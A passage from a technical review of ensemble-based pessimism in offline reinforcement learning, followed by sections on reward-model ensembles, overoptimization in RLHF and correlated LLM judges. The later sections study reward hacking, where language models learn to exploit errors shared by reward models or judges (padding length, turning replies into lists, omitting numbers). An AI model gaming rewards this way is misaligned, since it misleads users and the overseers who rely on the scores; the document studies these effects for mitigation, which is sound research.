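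According to Nikulin and colleagues, the networks' disagreement on recorded actions stabilizes as training continues, while their disagreement on random actions keeps growing for a very long time. Large batches only speed this up. Ordinary SAC-N reached the same ratio between the two on the same dataset when trained for 10 million steps. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how long and how fast the networks train as well as on where data are missing, and an engineer who stops early gets a weaker penalty without any warning.

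Even with large batches, 50 networks did not solve Hopper medium. Nikulin and colleagues succeeded only after adding layer normalization, which let them use 25 networks. The same change made the policy too cautious on HalfCheetah medium and lowered its score by almost ten points. Like An and colleagues, they measured disagreement on random actions, so their results don't test the weak directions either.

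### ReBRAC: two networks and a leash

The obvious rival to disagreement is distance. ReBRAC, which Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses only two Q-functions and trains the policy to maximize

Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. A similar penalty, with its own weight β₂, goes into the Bellman target. The rest is careful engineering: deeper networks, layer normalization, larger batches on the running tasks and a longer effective horizon in the ant mazes.

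On the 18 running datasets, ReBRAC averaged 81.2, compared with 84.4 for SAC-N and 85.2 for EDAC. Most of the ensembles' lead came from datasets where the recorded behaviour was poor or mixed. SAC-N scored 63.9 to ReBRAC's 51.0 on HalfCheetah medium-replay, and 31.3 to 8.1 on Hopper random. ReBRAC's squared-distance penalty pulls the policy toward bad recorded actions as strongly as toward good ones.

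The ranking reverses by a wide margin in the ant mazes. SAC-N and EDAC score 0 on the medium and large mazes, while ReBRAC averages 76.8 across all six maze datasets.

| Expert data | Imitation | EDAC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twirling a pen | 85.1 | 122.8 | 154.1 |
| Opening a door | 34.9 | −0.3 | 104.6 |
| Hammering a nail | 125.6 | 0.2 | 133.8 |

EDAC learned nothing useful from expert demonstrations of hammering, although copying them would have scored 125.6. Either its penalty failed to keep the policy away from actions that the whole ensemble overvalued, or its pessimism made the value estimates nearly uniform. The scores alone don't show which happened.

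Tarasov and colleagues then removed ReBRAC's parts one at a time. The average over all tasks fell from 72.2 to 11.4 without the policy's distance penalty, to 38.0 without layer normalization, and to 71.5 without the penalty in the target. Two Q-functions offer little protection on their own, as c(2) = 0.6 would suggest.

ReBRAC also needs tuning. Tarasov and colleagues chose β₁ and β₂ for each dataset using returns from the real environment, though they reported scores from new training runs. They also estimated the score a user could expect after testing only a limited number of policies. On the running tasks, a single policy trained with randomly chosen β₁ and β₂ averages 62.0, and the best of ten such policies averages 75.6.

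### Lowest for each action, or lowest for the policy?

Ensemble pessimism over Q-functions is still commonly used. *GEM* (2026) takes the minimum of its Q-functions, and *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a lower confidence bound. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) criticize SAC-N for taking the minimum separately for each action.

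Suppose there are two actions, left and right. One network values left at 10 and right at 0, and another values left at 0 and right at 10. According to both networks, a policy that picks each action half the time is worth 5. SAC-N takes the lowest value for each action, which is 0 for both, so it scores the policy at 0, a value that neither network gives it.

Chenreddy and Delage describe the ensemble's output as a set of possible value lists, one value per action, and score a policy by the worst list in the set. SAC-N corresponds to a box that contains every combination of the networks' values. A tighter set, the *convex hull*, allows only the networks' own lists and mixtures of them. An ellipsoid around the average list gives

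policy's value = mean − Υ · standard deviation

where both quantities refer to the value of the whole policy and Υ is the ellipsoid's radius. They also tried replacing the ensemble with an *Epinet*, a single network that produces different value estimates for different random inputs.

The gains were largest with little data. On LunarLander, a simple landing game, SAC-N scored 69 with 1,000 recorded steps, the convex hull 74 and the ellipsoid 97. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98, 100 and 104. All the tests used tasks with a short list of possible actions, so they give little evidence about continuous actions such as torques.

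The convex hull mainly reduces excess caution. It lies inside the box, so it can never score a policy lower than SAC-N does, and the two give the same answer for a policy that always picks the same action. Neither shape protects against an error shared by all the networks, because if every network gives the same wrong list, each set shrinks to that list. Chenreddy and Delage add in a footnote that the training loss alone permits this collapse to a single estimate, and that preventing it takes early stopping, a built-in prior or something similar. They leave guarantees for finite datasets to future work.

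### What calibration on held-out data promises

Another idea is to check the disagreement against recorded steps that the networks did not train on. The method in *UNIQ* does this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns held-out errors into a threshold with a guarantee. It learns value functions V, which rate states instead of actions, and sets aside a fifth of the data. On each held-out step it computes the Bellman residual

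residual = |r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)|

using the ensemble's average V. The threshold q is roughly the 90th percentile of these residuals. Dividing the ensemble's standard deviation at a state by q gives a score u, and where u is high the method learns a more cautious value.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine running datasets, compared with 81.6 for the method it extends and 92.9 for EDAC. According to an estimate in its own paper, it used about a tenth of EDAC's memory. It is less clear how much the calibration contributes. In a test on four datasets with one training run each, removing it cut the average from 59.4 to 45.2, and about three quarters of that drop came from Hopper medium-replay, where the score fell from 59.3 to 16.1. But the two versions also differed on that dataset in their direct disagreement penalty, which had a weight of 1 in the version without calibration and was absent from the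 full version. With the same penalty weight of 1, the calibrated version scored 13.7. The penalty subtracts the raw standard deviation, which q does not affect, so its weight still has to be set for each dataset.

The guarantee is sound but narrow. If a new step comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its residual will be below q at least 90 percent of the time. However, the residual measures whether neighbouring values are consistent, not whether they are right. If V were too high by 10 at every state, the residual would shift by only 0.1 at γ = 0.99. Also, q rescales all the disagreement in a task by the same number, so like λ it cannot correct a wrong ranking. *UNIQ* describes q as a scale factor and disclaims any guarantee for individual states.

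A policy that moves off the data breaks the remaining condition, because its steps no longer come from the same source. Even a small move can be enough, since one step in ten may exceed the threshold. If those steps are rewarding, the policy can take them all the time while the 90 percent figure stays true of the dataset. Statisticians can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to held-out steps that resemble the new ones, and *UNIQ* mentions this as a possible extension. But the correction fails where the policy does something nobody recorded, because there are no steps to reweight.

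## MSG: separate targets and the source of disagreement

SAC-N trains all its networks toward one shared target, which has pessimism built into it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that such a target, though meant to lower value estimates, can raise some of them. The paper's method, *Model Standard-deviation Gradients* (MSG), gives each network its own target. The paper's theoretical comparison of the two designs also helps explain why disagreement among the networks can fail to reveal an error they all share.

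### One target or many

Suppose three Q-functions value the policy's next action at 10, 8 and 6, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. With separate targets, network i trains toward

targetᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

so the three targets are 10, 8.2 and 6.4. With a shared pessimistic target, all three train toward

target = r + γ · (mean of the Qⱼ(s′, a′) − their standard deviation)

which is 6.73. If the networks fit their targets exactly, the mean minus one standard deviation at the recorded action is 6.73 either way. But the networks with separate targets still disagree there, by a standard deviation of 1.47, so their uncertainty about the future carries back to earlier steps. The networks with a shared target agree completely. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise warns that diversity can collapse when targets are shared, and tries four independent Q-functions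 instead.

MSG applies pessimism only when training the policy. The policy maximizes the mean of the Q-functions minus their standard deviation times a weight, which was 4 or 8 in the D4RL tests. Both weights are larger than in SAC-N, where even the minimum of 500 networks corresponds to a weight of about 3.

### How a penalty becomes a bonus

Training a network on one input also changes its predictions at others. The *neural tangent kernel*, Θ(x, x′), measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way. It is the inner product of two gradients, which describe how the predictions at x and x′ respond to small changes in the network's weights. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and shifts during training. In an infinitely wide network with suitable scaling, it is the same for every random start and stays fixed. Correcting the predictions at the training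 inputs x₁, x₂, … then moves the prediction at a new input x by

Σₖ wₖ(x) · (correction at xₖ)

where the numbers wₖ(x) depend only on the inputs and the architecture. They can be negative. A straight line through points at 0 and 1, for example, predicts 2 · f(1) − f(0) at 2, so lowering the value at 0 raises the prediction at 2.

Ghasemipour and colleagues apply this to Bellman updates for a fixed policy. Let R be the list of recorded rewards, and let C be the table of numbers wₖ that link each next state and action (s′, a′) to the recorded ones. Let uᵢ be what training leaves of member i's random start at each (s′, a′). Repeated updates multiply these quantities by B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and the pessimistic values approach

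separate targets: B·C·R − √(average of (B·uᵢ)²)

shared target: B·C·R − B·√(average of uᵢ²)

The averages are over ensemble members, and the squares and square roots apply to each entry of a list separately. Both formulas assume that γ times the size of C is below 1, since otherwise the updates may diverge. Both include B·C·R, the value without pessimism, so they differ only in the penalty. With separate targets, the penalty cannot be negative because the square root comes last, but with a shared target, the multiplication by B comes last, and negative entries in B can turn the penalty into a bonus.

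In an example with two recorded steps and γ = 0.5, random initialization leaves the ensemble members' values with a standard deviation of 1 at the first step's next action and 2 at the second's. The shared target for the second step therefore falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the coefficient linking the first step's next action to the second recorded action is −1.5, this fall raises the value at the first step's next action by 1.5. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1 there still leaves a bonus of 0.5. With separate targets, the same coefficient increases the disagreement instead. If the initial deviations at the two next actions are independent, the standard deviation at the first becomes √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8, all of which is subtracted from that action's value.

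The formulas also imply that a shared target can penalize too heavily. When B has no negative entries, the shared penalty adds up the standard deviations across steps, whereas separate targets let independent deviations partly cancel. If every step adds an independent deviation with standard deviation 1 and γ is 0.99, the shared penalty approaches 100 and the separate one about 7.

To check that bonuses occur, Ghasemipour and colleagues evaluated the shared formula on random data. States and actions each had 30 dimensions, the Q-functions were linear, γ was 0.5, and each dataset held five episodes of five steps. Of 1,000 runs, 221 met the convergence condition and gave a bonus for at least one next action. The rate among convergent runs may be higher, because the 1,000 include runs that failed the condition. However, 25 steps are very few for 60 dimensions, and the bonuses may have been too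 small to mislead a policy.

Shared targets did well in another toy problem. An agent moved right along a line, and the data had a gap in the middle. Uncertainty should be high in the gap and to its left, where the agent still has to cross it, and low to its right. Separate targets produced this pattern, and both shared-target designs gave similar lower bounds.

### Results in the ant mazes

The largest differences appeared in D4RL's ant mazes, where the recorded runs follow arbitrary paths and the agent has to join pieces of them to reach the goal. The table compares MSG with *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), which avoids evaluating actions outside the data and was then the best method on these mazes. Scores are the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

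| Maze and data | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |
| Average | 63.0 | 74.4 | 83.6 |

With 64 networks, MSG's average also exceeds the 76.8 that ReBRAC later reached. MSG's figures come from the best of eight settings for each maze, chosen by real returns. Small ensembles were more sensitive to these settings, especially in the large mazes.

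Ghasemipour and colleagues then changed two lines of code to give all members a shared target, using either the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation or the minimum. Both versions failed completely in the medium and large mazes, with 4 networks and with 64. This is strong evidence that separate targets matter for MSG, but it doesn't establish why, because either too much pessimism or too little could explain the scores. The version with the standard deviation used the same heavy weights as MSG, and a penalty that accumulates over hundreds of steps could hide a distant reward. A misplaced bonus could also mislead the policy.

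Separate networks are expensive. An ensemble of 64 trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper designs:

- *multi-head* ensembles, which share every layer except the last;
- *multi-input multi-output* (MIMO) ensembles, which pass several copies of the input through one network and read off several predictions;
- *batch ensembles*, which share their main weights and give each member a small set of multipliers.

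With 64 members, the multi-head version ran at 88 percent of the single network's speed. Batch ensembles did best of the three on the running tasks, but all three were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. One plausible reason is that members that share layers also share errors, as in the robot model with five outputs on one network.

### Why SAC-N succeeds with a shared target

On the running tasks, the case against shared targets is weaker. With four networks, the version that shared a mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single network. *Why So Pessimistic?* is inconsistent about the shared-minimum version, which it describes as level with MSG in the main text but well behind in an appendix. With 64 networks, the shared-minimum version's performance fell substantially on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's barely changed.

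SAC-N also uses a shared minimum, yet it beat CQL on most of the running datasets. The choice of N may explain much of this contrast, because An and colleagues tuned it for each task. A fixed N of 64 is more pessimistic than their values for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and less pessimistic than their value for Hopper. MSG sets the weight on disagreement separately from the number of networks, so adding networks only makes the estimate of the standard deviation more precise.

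SAC-N's failure in the medium and large mazes fits Ghasemipour and colleagues' results better. But a shared target does not necessarily cause failure there if the pessimism is mild. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) uses a shared target with ten Q-functions on a newer set of ant mazes, with a weight of only 0.5 on disagreement, and sets that weight to zero for mazes with a simulated humanoid. *GEM* also trains its Q-functions toward a shared target.

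### Why disagreement misses a shared error

Separate targets guarantee only that the pessimistic value lies below the ensemble's mean. If the mean is far above the true value, the pessimistic value can be too. The kernel helps explain how this happens. The simplest case is ordinary regression, where a network learns labels yₖ at inputs xₖ.

Let f₀ be the network's prediction before training. Gradient descent moves the prediction at x in small steps, each a sum of Θ(x, xₖ) times the remaining error at xₖ. Because the kernel is fixed, the total change has the form Σₖ Θ(x, xₖ) · aₖ. Training ends when every training error is zero, so the numbers aₖ must satisfy

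Σₖ Θ(xⱼ, xₖ) · aₖ = yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ) for every j

Solving these equations gives the trained prediction:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σₖ wₖ(x) · (yₖ − f₀(xₖ))

Collecting the labels in one term and the random start in the other gives

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · yₖ + [f₀(x) − Σₖ wₖ(x) · f₀(xₖ)]

The first term extrapolates from the labels and is the same for every member. The bracketed term differs between members but contains no labels, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the labels. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives this split, including a version for training that stops early, at a fixed time. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses it to separate a fixed mean from a random term that accounts for all the uncertainty.

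Suppose there is one training input, x₁, and its link to x is 0.8. Three members start from different random predictions.

| Member | Start at x₁ | Start at x | Random part | Prediction if the label is 10 | Prediction if the label is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 7.7 | 79.7 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 81.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 7.3 | 79.3 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

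If the true value at x is 0, the mean is wrong by 8 with the first label and by 80 with the second, but the disagreement is 0.73 in both cases. Disagreement reflects how loosely the training inputs constrain the prediction at x, not whether the shared extrapolation is right. An optimizer can exploit this because higher rewards in the data can make the extrapolated value rise more steeply without changing the penalty.

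The extrapolation can be wrong even when the networks are flexible enough to represent the truth. Jiménez and colleagues call this *estimation bias* and attribute it to finite data and regularization. Adding members does not remove it. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that, for simplified networks whose hidden features are random and untrained, an infinite ensemble of large models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Averaging removes the random differences between members and leaves the extrapolation they share.

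Q-functions are harder to analyse because their labels include their own estimates. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for infinitely wide Q-functions with separate targets and a fixed policy. The rewards appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the disagreement. They are also absent from both penalties in the MSG theorem, so separate targets correct the penalty's sign but do not help detect errors that all the ensemble members share.

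Zanger and colleagues turn this into a method, UVU, that estimates the disagreement without using any real rewards. It starts with a fixed random network g and treats it as if it were a true Q-function. That implies an artificial reward for each recorded step:

artificial reward = g(s, a) − γ · g(s′, a′)

A second network is then trained to recover g from these rewards, and it succeeds only where the data cover the policy's future. At infinite width, half the expected squared difference between the two networks equals the variance of an ensemble of ordinary Q-functions. The real task can affect this uncertainty only through the policy's choice of actions.

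### From infinite to real networks

The split is exact only at infinite width, but Lee and colleagues found that it described finite networks well across several architectures, including how predictions varied within an ensemble. In networks trained on 128 images of handwritten digits, the wider the layers, the less the kernel changed during training.

MSG is further from this ideal because its D4RL networks have layers of only 256 units and train for millions of steps on changing targets. Finite networks also learn *features*, internal representations shaped by the labels, so the labels can affect disagreement in ways the fixed kernel rules out. In the limit, doubling every reward would double the mean and leave the disagreement unchanged, but in a real ensemble both may grow.

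Ghasemipour and colleagues compared two scalings on their toy problem with a gap in the data. Under the scaling that the theory assumes, the useful pattern of uncertainty faded as they widened the networks from 32 to 32,768 units, and the disagreement became very small. Under the other scaling, which allows even very wide networks to learn features, the pattern survived. They hypothesize that feature learning is responsible.

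The kernel result therefore explains how shared errors can arise, but it doesn't prove that disagreement in real ensembles is independent of the labels. Feature learning might make some shared errors show up as disagreement. It might also create new shared errors if all the members learn the same misleading feature.

### Randomized prior functions

One remedy is to add randomness that training cannot remove. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each member a second random network whose weights never change. The member's prediction is the sum

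prediction = trainable network + fixed random network

and training fits this sum to the data. The members still agree at recorded inputs, because each trainable part learns to cancel its fixed part there. Elsewhere the cancellation is incomplete, so their predictions spread out.

Osband and colleagues designed prior functions for exploration. If an agent has never received a reward, every resampled copy of its data contains only zero rewards, and all members may predict zero everywhere. With prior functions, some members are likely to predict a positive value in an unvisited state, which gives the agent a reason to go there. In one test, an agent had to choose correctly at every one of up to 60 steps to earn the reward. Of the methods tested, only the ensemble with prior functions could solve large versions of this problem. It was also the only one that learned to swing up a pole on a cart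 when moving the cart reduced the reward.

The benefit may carry over to offline training. In the earlier example with three actions, all five members valued action C at about 2.5, although its true value was 0. Suppose prior functions added a standard deviation of 2 at C and almost none at the recorded action A. A penalty with λ = 1 would then lower C's estimated value to about 0.5 and leave A's at 0.94, so the optimizer would choose A.

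In the kernel picture, however, the fixed network only changes the member's random start. This increases disagreement among members without correcting the extrapolation they share, and the extra disagreement still isn't based on labels. The size of the fixed networks is another setting to choose, much like λ. The fixed networks also usually have the same architecture as the trainable ones, so their outputs vary little between inputs that the architecture treats as similar. If the network represents two postures almost identically but only one leads to a fall, prior functions may add little disagreement about the difference between them.

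He et al. choose the added function so that, at infinite width, the ensemble matches exact Bayesian inference. They prove that the result is more conservative than a standard ensemble. In Bayesian inference, a measure of uncertainty can ignore the labels and still be useful. If the true function came from the assumed random distribution, the variance would equal the expected squared error. An optimizer could not exploit the mean on average, because the mean would be the correct expectation wherever the data led the optimizer to search. But there is little reason to think that a robot's true Q-function resembles a randomly initialized network.

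*Can we trust our models?* (2026) takes a similar position on classifiers in reply to Jiménez and colleagues. It proves that the spread of a calibrated model cannot encode bias, but argues that the spread can still be trusted locally.

Direct evidence for prior functions in offline training is limited. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that prior functions improve an ensemble's joint predictions across several inputs, and that resampling the data helps further when the amount of noise varies between inputs. Zanger and colleagues tested ensembles with prior functions offline, in a grid world where the agent could reject tasks it was unsure about. On the largest grid, the average return was 3.39 with random rejection, 4.64 with a 3-member ensemble and 6.53 with 35 members. UVU scored 6.72 with a single multi-head model. These agents used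 uncertainty only to reject tasks. No policy was trained against it, so the test provides little evidence about exploitation.

### When MSG needs more than an ensemble

Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is sometimes not enough, because the data may be too narrow or the networks' architecture biased. They therefore add an optional term to each Q-function's loss, modelled on CQL:

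α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

The term acts whether or not the members agree, so it can reduce a shared overestimate.

They found that the term could be necessary in two situations. The first is when the dataset contains only expert behaviour. With no examples of bad actions in the data, all the members may extrapolate high values to actions outside it. The second is in tasks such as Hopper or Walker2d, where a small deviation can lead to a fall.

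The term also helped in the ant mazes. With 64 networks, the best setting had α above zero on five of the six datasets, all but the large maze with play data. Too large an α was worse than none for every ensemble of four or more networks. For a new dataset, Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend starting with a heavy penalty on disagreement and then searching for a suitable α.

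## Language models trained against several reward models

Language models make it unusually easy to see what an optimizer does with an error shared by several reward models, because a person can often find the error by reading the overrated text. When several Q-functions overrate the same torque, finding the error requires a simulator.

A *reward model* is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number r that rates the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, using the same formula as RENEW but with r in place of the log-likelihood.

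The optimizer is either *best-of-n sampling* or reinforcement learning, usually with PPO. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to write high-scoring responses. A *KL penalty* subtracts reward when the model makes a response much more likely than it originally was, which keeps the model close to its starting point.

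The reward model is trained on a fixed dataset, and optimization then moves the language model's outputs away from that data, as in offline reinforcement learning. Predicted reward and real quality rise together at first, but with more optimization, predicted reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, and it is the counterpart of model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning.

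### Five reward models and a gold standard

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used an artificial setup designed by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, because asking people to judge every stage of training would be expensive. In this setup, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaces human judges. It compares pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, learn from those comparisons. The gold model also scores the optimized language model at the end.

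Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random initialization of the final layer. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. In some runs, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

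With best-of-n sampling, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization even at n = 12,500, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no visible loss in performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which constrained the language model enough to lower its final score. Penalizing disagreement also limited its growth, as intended. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about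 20 percent when it trained on the penalized score.

Tests with random label noise probably overstate the benefit of ensembles, though. Randomly flipped labels follow no pattern, so each network tends to fit them differently, and combining the networks removes much of the damage. If annotators consistently overrated long answers, all five networks would learn to overrate them too.

The sample outputs are also mixed. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was a major hub until it reached its length limit. The one trained with the variance penalty wrote a tidy paragraph but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A small language model may not have learned the correct location, but neither the ensemble nor the gold model is a reliable check on such facts.

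### Same pretraining or different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, with different random seeds for the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members share a pretrained network, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles whose members come from different pretrained networks.

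Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the reward models' scores comparable. The training formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. One member of the ensemble could then always have the lowest score just because of its constant, which would make the minimum useless. To prevent this, they added a training term that pulls the two rewards in each pair toward a sum of zero.

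On held-out summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models predicted human preferences about equally well, with an average accuracy of 71.4 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8. They differed much more on summaries selected for high reward. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average reward of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretrained network rated these choices at 2.63, and those from other pretrained networks rated them at 2.35. Ensembles that share a pretrained network therefore miss about half of the disagreement that different pretraining reveals.

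The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the original language model. All ensembles have five members of the largest size.

| Reward used for choosing | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
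| Different pretraining, mean − s.d. | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Different pretraining helped, but pessimism did not help beyond averaging. It had a slight advantage only with smaller reward models on the summaries.

Under reinforcement learning, even the more diverse ensembles could fail. Using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 and scored the summaries with the larger reward model. The score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model, from −0.46 to −1.31 for the mean of five with the same pretraining, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of five with different pretraining. Diverse ensembles with larger members showed no such fall. However, the larger reward model used for scoring had been trained on the same preference data. Judgments by a separate language model not trained on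 that data showed more overoptimization.

### What the members rewarded in common

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the language models had picked up during training:

- Assistant replies turned into lists. About 8 percent of the replies in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50 percent after training on the ensemble.
- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the original post doubled too.
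- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. A summary that says a footballer appeared in court "with his brothers" cannot get the number of brothers wrong.

The preference data partly explain the longer summaries, since people preferred slightly longer ones, but training produced summaries far longer than those. The data do less to explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The reward models apparently extrapolated, in similar ways, to a preference that the labels did not directly contain. The kernel account of shared error predicts this kind of failure, since ensemble members can disagree about details while extrapolating alike.

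The test is slightly weaker evidence against pessimism than it looks, because Eisenstein and colleagues trained these policies on the ensemble mean rather than the minimum. Using the minimum might have limited the use of lists somewhat, since the share of lists reached 50 percent for only three of the five individual members. It would have done little about length, which grew under every member.

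Later work supports the emphasis on pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of pretrained language models. Their value biases differed systematically by family, even when the source and amount of preference data were the same. Five reward models fine-tuned from Llama would therefore tend to share Llama's biases, and disagreement among them would not reveal those biases.

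### Other ways to combine scores

The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested turn out to be closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula:

pessimistic reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

A very large β gives the mean of the members' scores, and a β near zero gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The result cannot fall below the lowest member's score, so no choice of β corrects an error that all members share.

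In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that detecting such an error requires evidence beyond the scores. Their experimental results on averaging also match those of Eisenstein and colleagues. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models were used to choose among them. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, and selecting by the minimum or with a disagreement penalty gave one for 10.8 percent, a difference well within the noise. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37 percent of the problems. Compared with single reward models, the ensemble reduced overestimation of answer quality more clearly than it improved the choice of answer.

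Disagreement may be more useful for deciding which responses to ignore. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using two general-purpose language models as *judges*. The judges graded each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. The model wrote eight responses to each question and learned from how far each response's reward was above or below the group's average. When the judges disagreed strongly about a response, Liu and colleagues replaced its reward with that average, so the response had no effect on training.

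On a medical benchmark, the language model scored 0.296 after training with one judge, 0.338 with the other and 0.307 with the mean of both. Using the mean but dropping the roughly 5 percent of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. A more elaborate version reached 0.364, but one of its judges was GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the benchmark. These results slightly qualify the earlier findings, because plain averaging was not the best use of two judges. However, this filtering can drop only responses on which the judges differ.

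Liu and colleagues report response lengths for four single judges, and training with any of them raised the average from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. A direct penalty on length worked much better than consensus among judges could have. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the benchmark score rose slightly. Once someone has read the outputs and identified a shared error, a targeted penalty can reduce it even if the judges never disagree.

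Other methods detect unfamiliar responses without anyone having to identify the pattern first. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) still uses ensemble disagreement to detect them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes responses whose internal representations are far from those in the fine-tuning data, much as Boney and colleagues penalized unfamiliar trajectories. Eisenstein and colleagues had called for distance-based methods like this one.

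### Panels of judges

Judges from different companies might seem more independent than reward models with different random seeds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often such judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel's average error varies as much as that of

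n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. The table gives the results on 400 pairs with known answers. *Frontier* judges are the most capable commercial models, and the open-weight ones are small.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
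| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The frontier judges made fewer mistakes than the weak ones, but a larger share of their mistakes coincided, even between models from different companies. Adding weak judges made the panel more independent, but its vote was no more accurate than that of the three best judges alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel's vote was the most accurate.

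In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Different pretraining is thus a weaker safeguard than the results of Eisenstein and colleagues might suggest, at least among the strongest judges. Both studies measured correlations on fixed sets of responses, and optimizing against the judges may make their shared errors more frequent.

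In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using one judge to give rewards and a panel of three frontier judges to check them. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

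The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A panel of both judges might therefore catch many individual errors but still be prone to the same kinds.

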